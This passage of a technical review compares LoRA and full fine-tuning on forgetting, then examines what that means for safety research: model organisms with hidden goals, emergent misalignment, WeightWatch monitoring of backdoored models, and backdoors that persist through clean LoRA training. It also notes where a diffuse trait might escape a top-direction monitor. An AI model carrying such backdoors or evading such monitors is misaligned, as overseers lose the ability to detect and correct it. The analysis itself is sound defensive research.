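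LoRA and full fine-tuning began with equal accuracy on MultiNLI. As training continued on new tasks, LoRA forgot earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning at every rank, and fastest at the lowest ranks. Each task added its own intruder dimensions to the LoRA models, while the fully fine-tuned model kept most of its pretrained singular vectors. With α fixed at 8, even the high-rank LoRA models had many intruder dimensions and forgot much more than full fine-tuning.

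The results fit the idea that accumulated intruders cause forgetting, but they are correlational. Changing the rank affects more than the number of intruders, and the team didn't report scaling down the intruders in these models to see whether performance on the earlier tasks recovered. The result also isn't universal, since LoRA forgot far less than full fine-tuning over a sequence of language tasks in the BERT-base experiments described earlier.

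The results from training on a sequence of tasks don't directly contradict the finding that LoRA forgets less after one task. The single-task experiments on RoBERTa measured loss on pretraining text, while the sequential experiments measured accuracy on tasks learned during fine-tuning. A method could preserve one kind of knowledge better than the other.

### Where perplexity starts to rise

In their threshold study, Xie and Alanwar multiplied each trained LoRA update by a factor s, as they did when searching for intruders, and measured the model's perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token. A model that always split its probability evenly among ten tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 10.

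| Adapter | Median intruder threshold (s) | Perplexity at s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, r = 256 | 0.65 | 9.7 | 9,092 | not given |
| Mamba-2.8B, r = 256 | 1.00 | 9.8 | 14.2 | 2,478 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, r = 256 | 1.74 | 7.2 | 13.7 | 15,562 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, r = 16 | 3.80 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 7.8 |

Xie and Alanwar define the onset of forgetting as the first s at which perplexity exceeds 1.5 times the original model's. Across 16 adapters, the onset had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the median intruder threshold. The onset was between 0.8 and 2.3 times the threshold, typically 1.4. Changing the cutoff from 1.5 to 1.2 or 2.0 made little difference.

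But some of this correlation would appear even if intruders were harmless, because the intruder threshold and the onset of forgetting are both values of s, which is a multiple of the trained update. If two adapters are identical except that one's trained update is twice as strong, the stronger one reaches any given strength at half the value of s, so its intruder threshold and onset of forgetting are both half as large. Comparing the median threshold with a simpler predictor of forgetting, such as the inverse of the update's norm, would show how much the intruders add to the prediction.

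The match was looser in a second batch of 59 adapters. Forgetting began at 0.28 to 2.97 times the median threshold, the strength at which half of a model's matrices have an intruder. In 17 cases, it began while most of the matrices had no intruders. SmolLM2-1.7B had no intruders at its trained strength, and its perplexity passed the cutoff at half the median threshold.

### Equal-sized changes above and below the threshold

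To separate the size of an update from its position relative to the threshold, Xie and Alanwar divided each adapter's matrices into those predicted to be above the threshold and those predicted to be below it. They scaled the updates in one group at a time, matching the total Frobenius norm between the two conditions.

On Mistral at rank 256, changing the upper group of 221 matrices raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340, while changing the lower group raised it to 39. Perplexity grows exponentially with log loss, so the 240-fold ratio between these perplexities exaggerates the difference. The increases in log loss were about 7.6 and 2.1, a ratio of 3.6.

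The differences on the other models were smaller. On Qwen, perplexity rose by 4.20 when the upper group changed and by 2.69 when the lower group changed, a ratio of 1.56. The ratio on Llama was about 1.5. These are ratios of increases in perplexity, while Mistral's 240 is a ratio of the perplexities themselves. Calculated the same way as Mistral's, Qwen's ratio would be about 1.2.

Xie and Alanwar consider the ratios lower bounds, because matching the norms pushed some matrices in the lower group past their own thresholds. The results show that the total norm of an update doesn't fully determine the damage, but they don't show that intruder dimensions explain the rest. The two groups contain different matrices, and some may be more sensitive to any change, wherever the threshold lies.

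The artificial updates described earlier could have avoided this problem, because they had equal norms in the same matrices and only some of them created intruders. But the reported results don't include perplexity. Measuring it after each update would test more cleanly whether intruders do more harm than other changes of the same size.

### Limiting the strength of an update

If crossing the threshold causes forgetting, keeping updates below it should reduce forgetting. Xie and Alanwar lowered α separately for each matrix in the Mistral rank-256 adapter so that each update would end training at no more than 70% of the predicted threshold. WikiText-2 perplexity then rose by 1.77 instead of 4.71, a 62% smaller increase.

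| Mistral-7B, rank 256 | Rise in WikiText-2 perplexity | Task perplexity | GSM8K | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0 | not given | not given | 62.6% |
| Standard LoRA | 4.71 | 1.427 | 64.6% | 53.4% |
| Capped strength | 1.77 | 1.333 | 66.0–68.4% | 57.8–58.5% |
| Half the learning rate | 1.12 | 1.318 | 68.8% | 59.0% |

The cap recovered about half of the accuracy lost on HellaSwag without reducing the score on GSM8K. But setting one lower α for the whole model, with the same average strength, worked about as well. Halving the learning rate did slightly better than the cap on every measure in the table. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from weakening the update overall rather than from giving each matrix its own threshold.

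Halving the learning rate also left far fewer of Mistral's matrices with intruders, so the result is compatible with intruders causing forgetting. Qwen is a better test because ordinary LoRA already leaves most of its matrices without intruders. Halving Qwen's learning rate cut the rise in perplexity from 0.35 to 0.14, a 60% reduction, compared with 76% on Mistral. Xie and Alanwar say this gained nothing because forgetting was already near its minimum. The change was small in absolute terms, but the weaker update still reduced forgetting by a large proportion in a model with few intruders.

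In another test on Qwen, they strengthened the updates in matrices below the threshold, bringing them closer to it. The rise in perplexity nearly tripled, from 0.35 to 0.99. Some of these matrices may have acquired intruders, since intruders usually appear at weaker updates than the formula predicts. If none did, this result also suggests that a stronger update can cause forgetting before any intruder appears.

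### Why full fine-tuning forgets without intruders

For the RoBERTa models with α = 2r, Shuttleworth and colleagues found that full fine-tuning forgot more than LoRA on every task, despite similar accuracy. Full fine-tuning also forgot far more when trained on code instructions, at a nearly equal HumanEval score. In both comparisons, the fully fine-tuned models had fewer intruders among their top ten singular vectors than the LoRA models.

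Counting weaker singular vectors doesn't fully explain why full fine-tuning can cause more forgetting than LoRA with fewer intruders. It might help explain the results on code instructions, where the two methods had similar numbers of intruders across the full spectrum. But even by that count, the fully fine-tuned RoBERTa models generally had fewer intruders than the LoRA models, and they still forgot more.

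Intruder dimensions may help explain why one LoRA model forgets more than another, but they don't explain the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest that when two models perform equally well on the target task, users should choose the one with fewer intruder dimensions. That is reasonable for two LoRA models, but between a LoRA model and a fully fine-tuned one, following it would often mean choosing the model that had forgotten more.

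A change spread over many directions can disturb a model without creating intruders. If x is a random input of length 1 with n entries, the average squared change in a layer's output is

average of ‖ΔWx‖² = ‖ΔW‖²/n

where ‖ΔW‖ is the update's Frobenius norm. The average doesn't depend on how the update spreads its strength across directions. For the earlier example with norm 12 and n = 4096, the root-mean-square change is 12/64, or about 0.19.

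The spread of the update does affect which inputs produce different outputs. With a diffuse update, the output changes by about 0.19 for nearly every input. With a rank-one update, the output typically changes by about 0.13, but it changes by 12 for an input aligned with the update's direction. Real inputs aren't random, so either kind of update could do more damage in practice. Still, a diffuse update can change a layer's outputs as much on average as an intruder dimension does, while hardly moving the top singular vectors.

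Forgetting could then come from strong new directions in LoRA and from many small changes in full fine-tuning. Xie and Alanwar say the two methods' updates have comparable squared norms at matched task performance, which fits this account. The account is still only a possibility, because they don't report how much their fully fine-tuned models forgot.

### The size of the update

A simpler explanation is that larger updates cause more forgetting, whichever method produces them. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K with rank-16 LoRA and penalized the squared distance between the adapter's weights and their starting values.

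They also tested LaLoRA, a version that penalizes some weights more than others. Before training, it runs the model on small batches from WinoGrande, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag and computes the squared gradient for each adapter weight. A large squared gradient suggests that changing the weight would harm performance on that kind of text, so LaLoRA penalizes that weight more. The table shows two strengths of each penalty.

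| Penalty | General accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| Equal for all weights, weaker | 63.3% | 24.8% |
| Equal for all weights, stronger | 65.7% | 18.4% |
| LaLoRA, weaker | 63.5% | 25.3% |
| LaLoRA, stronger | 64.9% | 24.0% |

The weaker equal penalty reduced forgetting without lowering GSM8K accuracy, so part of the original update was unnecessary for the task. The stronger equal penalty reduced forgetting further but lowered GSM8K accuracy by 6.4 points. LaLoRA kept almost as much general accuracy as the stronger penalty and lost only 0.8 points on GSM8K. Which weights change therefore seems to matter as well as how much they change, although the GSM8K scores are noisy, with standard deviations of up to 3.6 points over three seeds.

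Sliwa and colleagues measured general accuracy on the same three benchmarks they drew the batches from, which could make LaLoRA look better than it would on unrelated tests. But forgetting fell on all three even when the batches came from WinoGrande or ARC-Challenge alone. They didn't count intruder dimensions, which both penalties may have weakened. The results therefore support the idea that update size affects forgetting, but they don't rule out an effect of intruders.

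### Distance from the base model's outputs

Another explanation measures what the model does instead of how its weights have changed. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that forgetting depends on how far fine-tuning moves the model's output probabilities on the new task. They measure the distance with the KL divergence,

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) log(π₀(y)/π(y))

where π₀(y) is the original model's probability for an output y and π(y) is the tuned model's. If the original model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, moving to 0.6 and 0.4 produces a divergence of 0.02. Moving to 0.9 and 0.1 produces 0.51. Both changes make the first answer the model's top choice, so two models can have the same accuracy at very different distances from the original.

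Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings. At similar accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning forgot less and had moved less from the original model, as measured by KL divergence. A curve relating forgetting to KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

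They tested the idea more directly on a small image network. The network first learned to classify digits and clothing, and was then trained only to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so many different output distributions could score perfectly. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting on clothing. Supervised training caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when its labels came from the perfect-scoring distribution closest to the original model's outputs.

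This last result is good evidence that the choice among equally correct outputs affects forgetting, at least in a small network. KL divergence predicts forgetting less reliably in larger models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, and finds a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and performance losses on other tasks, so a linear fit would explain about 27% of the variation. Some models with a larger KL divergence forgot less. The paper estimates the divergence from only 100 examples, so measurement error may have weakened the correlation.

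If full fine-tuning moves the model's outputs further than LoRA does, KL divergence could explain why it forgets more at equal accuracy. However, Shenfeld and colleagues compared training objectives, not LoRA with full fine-tuning. They also report that the size of the weight change did not consistently track forgetting, which is evidence that update size alone doesn't explain it.

The KL account and the intruder account could both be right, because a change in the weights can cause forgetting only by changing the model's outputs, and an intruder may be one way of changing them. One could test this by scaling intruders down and measuring KL divergence on the target task. If divergence and forgetting both fell while accuracy stayed the same, the intruders would have been moving the outputs further than the task required.

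### Keeping updates away from old directions, or within them

Researchers have built LoRA-like methods on two opposite constraints. One confines the update to the pretrained model's main directions, which should reduce forgetting if new directions cause it. If forgetting instead comes from interference with the main directions, the update should avoid them, as the other method requires.

*PiCa* (Hwang, Cho and Kim, 2026) restricts the update's outputs to the space spanned by the top output singular vectors of W0. With this restriction, Gemma-2B averaged 67.60% on commonsense tasks, compared with 63.18% for a random space of the same size. It also scored 52.77% on GSM8K, almost the same as full fine-tuning's 52.69%. The model therefore learned these tasks well without moving outside the main pretrained output space. But these scores only measure performance on the target tasks, so they are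 little evidence about forgetting. PiCa could also create intruders by the usual definition, because an equal mixture of 256 old vectors has a cosine of only 0.06 with each.

Xiong and Xie (2025) test the opposite constraint in *OPLoRA*, removing every part of the update that lies along the top k input or output singular vectors of W0. They prove that this leaves those vectors and their singular values unchanged. With k set to 16 or 128, they report less forgetting than with ordinary LoRA on Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and competitive scores on the target tasks.

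This weakens the case that new directions are harmful in themselves, because OPLoRA doesn't prevent them. In the example matrix with ten large singular values, an update of strength 12 at right angles to all ten top vectors would satisfy the constraint and still become the top intruder. The constraint also doesn't necessarily make the update much smaller. Removing 128 of 4,096 directions on each side would remove only about 6% of a random update's squared norm, although a trained update could lose more. Counting intruders in OPLoRA models would help distinguish between the explanations. If these models have as many strong intruders as ordinary LoRA models but forget less, interference with the old directions probably causes more of the forgetting than the new directions themselves.

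## What follows for studies of safety training

Safety researchers often give a model a known trait, such as a hidden goal or a habit of bad advice, and then study what the training changed or whether more training removes the trait. They call these models "model organisms". Many researchers make them with LoRA because it needs less memory and compute than full fine-tuning. *AuditBench* (2026), for example, uses rank-64 adapters to give models hidden behaviours for auditors to find. A deployed model may have had full fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both, so some of what researchers find in a LoRA-trained organism may be due to LoRA and may not apply to the deployed model.

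### Traits trained in with LoRA

One widely studied trait is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, also behaves badly on unrelated questions. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, using LoRA adapters on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

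LoRA settings vary widely between such studies. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) includes a rank-1 adapter with α = 256, which gives a multiplier (α/r) of 256 instead of the more usual 2. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses rank 32 and α = 64 with the rsLoRA rule, so its multiplier is 64/√32, or about 11. Both use low learning rates, so the multiplier alone doesn't show how strong the trained updates are.

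LoRA settings can affect whether the trait appears at all. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) compares a rank-64 recipe with a rank-16 one, and only the rank-64 recipe produced misalignment that spread beyond the training data. The recipes also differ in α and in which layers they adapt, so it's unclear which difference was responsible. But a researcher who tried only the rank-16 recipe might have concluded that the data was harmless.

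Other work traces emergent misalignment to a single direction in the model's activations, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews an experiment in which removing one such direction at every layer reduced an organism's rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Organisms trained on different data had similar directions. But all of them were low-rank fine-tunes of the same released model, so the evidence doesn't show whether full fine-tuning would lead to the same direction.

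That direction was also nearly orthogonal to the output direction of a rank-1 adapter (cosine 0.04), and removing it from the adapter's update reduced misalignment only from 17% to 13%. Later layers apparently turn the adapter's output into the harmful direction. If so, LoRA and full fine-tuning could produce the same harmful activations through quite different singular vectors, and a difference in their weights wouldn't prove that the trait works differently in the two models.

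Alderete and colleagues compared LoRA and full fine-tuning more directly on a safety task. Their prompt classifiers scored almost the same but made different errors on new kinds of prompt. The study tested how classifiers judge prompts, though, not a model's own misbehaviour.

### Traces left by narrow data

An organism can also differ from a deployed model because of its training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 organisms, including six that Turner and colleagues had trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice. They ran each model on 10,000 ordinary texts, before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They used the model itself to translate these differences into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the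 words included "culinary", although the ordinary texts were unrelated to food.

An AI agent received these words, along with text generated by adding the differences to the model's activations. With up to five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

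Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting on data that all shares one theme. When they replaced the fine-tuned activations along the trace with the original model's, loss on the training data rose in all three models tested, and loss on ordinary text fell in two. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary text removed most of the trace, but the models learned the false facts less well. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

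Model organisms may therefore be easier to interpret than deployed models, whether or not the organisms were trained with LoRA. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also finds that, for most interpretability techniques and families of organisms, a technique's success depends substantially on how the organism was trained. A comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning needs to use the same training data for both, or the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of the data.

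### Monitoring a model through its update

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) describes WeightWatch, a method that uses the singular vectors of an update to monitor a model while it runs. It requires the weights from before and after fine-tuning but none of the training data. In each layer, WeightWatch computes ΔW for the attention output matrix and the last feedforward matrix and keeps the top 20 output singular vectors of each, or 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model. It then runs the model on ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest cosine between the activations and each direction. It flags any later input with a token whose cosine falls outside one of these ranges, then widens that range to include the new value.

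Ordinary inputs can also cause false alarms by setting a new maximum or minimum. If inputs arrive in random order, the nth one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum in a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this limit falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs.

The main tests used models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model comply with harmful requests. The table shows how often WeightWatch flagged a triggered conversation by the time the model had answered, for the three trigger types tested with both methods.

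| Trigger type | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100% | 100% |
| CTBA | 100% | 100% |
| MTBA | 66.7% | 93.3% |

It also caught 99.8% of triggered conversations in models trained by reinforcement learning, and the false alarm rate stayed below 1% throughout. The summary of these results gives a range of 93% to 100%, which omits the 66.7% result. Zhong and Raghunathan think that result was low because the trigger words were common in the ordinary conversations. A repeat with different trigger words did much better.

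These results show that the method can work on both LoRA and full fine-tuning, but not that it works equally well on both, because the LoRA models came from another team, with one model per trigger type, while each figure for full fine-tuning averages 15 models. The comparison also groups models by training method rather than by how concentrated each update was.

The top 20 directions cover all of a rank-16 LoRA update. They hold at most √(20/385), or about 23%, of the squared Frobenius norm of a full fine-tuning update with a participation ratio of 385, the value Xie and Alanwar found for Qwen. A backdoor may still show up in those directions because it is a single strong rule. A milder trait spread over hundreds of directions might not, though the backdoor results can't show this.

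Some weaker results are consistent with this concern. On three models trained to forget certain topics, WeightWatch flagged between 36% and 95% of conversations about those topics. Political content made up about 2% to 4% of the fine-tuning data for OLMo, an open model, but automated descriptions of the monitored directions never mentioned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that this data may not have changed the model's behaviour. The change may instead have been outside the top 20 directions.

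They also tried the singular vectors of the tuned matrix itself, which can be computed without the original weights. Detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. Intruder dimensions could explain this difference if only some of the models had them, which one could check by counting them in each model.

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders, which break activations into separate features, may miss much of what an adapter adds if they were trained only on the original model's activations.

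### Backdoors that survive clean training

Researchers also use model organisms to test whether safety training removes a bad behaviour. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) fine-tuned backdoored models on clean data and measured how often the trigger still produced the attacker's chosen label. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA models with two types of trigger on three classification datasets, for 18 settings in total. The table gives the range across models and triggers.

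| Clean training data | Trigger still works after full fine-tuning | Trigger still works after LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 9–78% | 87–100% |
| CR (product reviews) | 20–100% | 84–100% |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 98–100% | 100% |

Full fine-tuning brought the rate below 50% in 8 of the 18 settings, and LoRA never did. But full fine-tuning does not reliably remove the backdoor either, since on CoLA the backdoor remained almost intact in every model.

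Luong and Chen explain LoRA's failure by the strength and direction of its updates. They analyse a linear classifier with weights W0 + sBA, where s takes the place of α/r. The margin on a triggered input is the score of the correct label minus the score of the attacker's label. Suppose W0 contributes −ρ_b σ₁(W0) to this margin and the update contributes at least sρσ₁(BA), where σ₁ is a matrix's largest singular value. The numbers ρ_b and ρ, at most 1, measure how directly each matrix pushes towards one label or the other. The correct label then wins if

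s > (ρ_b/ρ) × σ₁(W0)/σ₁(BA)

If the largest singular values are 10 for W0 and 0.5 for BA, with ρ_b = 0.6 and ρ = 0.3, the multiplier s must exceed 40, far above a typical value of 2. As printed, the theorem assumes only that W0's contribution is at least as negative as ρ_b implies, but a more negative contribution would need a larger s. The result holds if ρ_b gives the contribution's exact size. The condition on s is sufficient but not necessary, so a weaker update might still remove a backdoor.

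The measurements support the claim about strength. In BERT and RoBERTa, the largest singular value of the trained update was far below that of the pretrained weights in every layer examined. When the team scaled up a finished LoRA update to LLaMA, the backdoor kept working at small and moderate values of s, then failed abruptly at larger ones. Very large values also reduced accuracy on clean inputs.

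Factors other than strength also matter. The team's method, RoRA, randomly switches off some pretrained weights during training so that the adapter has to learn more of the task itself. It also penalizes overlap with pretrained directions and rescales the finished update to match W0's largest singular value. On RoBERTa with one type of trigger, randomly switching off weights alone, without rescaling, cut the backdoor's success rate on film reviews from 99.7% to 10.3%. The full method left the success rate at 2% to 17% on film reviews, but as high as 75% on CoLA.

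The theory doesn't explain why full fine-tuning does better than LoRA. In the models that Xie and Alanwar measured, full fine-tuning's strongest new direction was much weaker than LoRA's, so a rule based on strength alone might predict the opposite result. Those measurements used different models and covered only new directions, so they don't refute the theory. Comparing the spectra of both kinds of update in the backdoored models would be a better test.

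RoRA may also harm abilities that these experiments didn't test. It pushes the update away from old directions and makes it as strong as the strongest of them, which should produce intruder dimensions. The only reported measures are accuracy on clean task inputs and success of the backdoor.

A behaviour that survives LoRA training isn't necessarily hard to remove. Full fine-tuning on the same data might remove it, as it did in some of these settings. This evidence comes from classifiers and simple triggers, so we don't know whether it extends to traits like deception.

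### What reinforcement learning changes

Full fine-tuning can mean supervised training on written examples or reinforcement learning, and the two change the weights differently. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after each kind of training. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning.

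These sparse updates nevertheless had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. A 4096 × 4096 matrix can have full rank with only 4,096 nonzero entries, one in each row and column, or 0.02% of the total. So a sparse update isn't necessarily low-rank, and a LoRA update isn't a smaller version of a reinforcement learning update. Rank alone doesn't show how evenly the update's strength was spread.

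To test whether the changed weights were enough, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs with all the other weights frozen. The new models did as well as the originals or better, and more than 90% of their weights matched those of the originals. Between runs with different random seeds, about 60% of the changed weights overlapped, compared with 37% expected by chance.

The share of weights that changed depended more on the training data than on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers the model had written itself left 91.2% of weights unchanged. DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, left 81.4% unchanged when the text was close to what the model would already write, but only about 7% when it wasn't. A model organism trained on text from another source may therefore be a poor guide to a model trained on its own outputs, even if both had full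 fine-tuning.

Researchers disagree about what counts as an "unchanged" weight. Most of these models store weights in bfloat16, a format with about two to three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of 0.00005 to a stored weight is lost in rounding. Mukherjee and colleagues also treated any difference of up to 0.00001 as zero. Near 0.001, neighbouring values are only 0.0000076 apart, so a weight could move to the next value and still count as unchanged.

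Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, tested whether each weight had changed, adjusting for its size. Reinforcement learning still left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. But most of this sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate enough for small changes to survive rounding, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that it mostly disappeared in a more precise number format. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that the gradients are dense and that rounding discards the small updates, which is strong evidence against the idea that most weights receive no gradient.

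Zhu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning does tend to change certain parts of the weights, and that rounding only makes this tendency visible. Across five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms, the visible changes overlapped more than chance would predict. When they rotated a layer's weights without changing the model's function, the overlap fell to chance. They conclude that the structure of the pretrained weights influences where reinforcement learning changes them.

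That experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations. The smallest change that survives rounding depends on the size of the weight, so runs from the same model would show some overlap even if the underlying changes were random. Rotation alters the individual weights, so it also changes where small changes survive.

The singular vectors are better evidence that the updates differ, because they depend less on which individual entries crossed a rounding threshold. In the models that Zhu and colleagues examined, reinforcement learning changed both the top singular directions and the singular values less than supervised fine-tuning did. One comparison applied the two methods separately to Qwen3-14B and matched their mathematics results. As with LoRA and full fine-tuning, similar scores came with different changes to the weights.

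*Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that more weights change as reinforcement learning continues, so the difference depends on how long a model trains. Studies should therefore report training length as well as method.

Zhu and colleagues also suggest why LoRA can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. The useful weight changes avoid the top pretrained directions and barely alter the spectrum, so a small adapter may be able to approximate them. As evidence, they report that PiSSA, which starts from those top directions, did no better than ordinary LoRA and often collapsed at higher learning rates. This suggests that changing the top directions can be harmful, but it doesn't show that LoRA makes the same changes as full fine-tuning, or that an organism trained with LoRA would have the same side effects.

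### Checks for a study of safety training

The simplest check is to train the trait with both LoRA and full fine-tuning on identical data, tuning the learning rate separately for each, and test both models well outside that data. Askin and colleagues found that emergent misalignment spread more readily to new topics than to new tasks. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write a misleading summary. Tests that vary only the topic could therefore miss a difference between the two models.

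Each model also needs a harmless control. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* trains controls on the same prompts with good answers in place of bad ones, using the same settings and random seed. Training such controls with both LoRA and full fine-tuning would separate the trait's effects from the ordinary forgetting that each method causes.

Researchers should compare individual answers as well as overall rates. If a LoRA model and a fully fine-tuned model each misbehave on 100 of 500 prompts, about 20 of those prompts would coincide by chance. A larger overlap doesn't by itself show that the models learned the same thing, because some prompts are more likely than others to produce bad answers. A fairer baseline is the overlap between two models trained by the same method with different seeds. If the LoRA and fully fine-tuned models overlap as much as those two do, the choice of method probably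 matters little on those prompts.

A study can report each weight update's Frobenius norm, largest singular value and participation ratio, along with the number of intruder dimensions and the number format. Readers could use these figures to tell whether an auditing tool had been tested only on concentrated updates, but not to identify which directions cause the trait.

Testing whether the top directions of an update carry a trained trait requires changing the weights. A researcher can scale down those directions in both the LoRA and full fine-tuning updates, then measure the trait and the model's general ability. As a control, the researcher can instead remove the same Frobenius norm from the rest of each update. If the trait disappears only when the top directions shrink, they carry it in that model. If the LoRA model shows this pattern but the fully fine-tuned model doesn't, a monitor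 built on the top directions of model organisms trained with LoRA would be a poor choice for the fully fine-tuned model.
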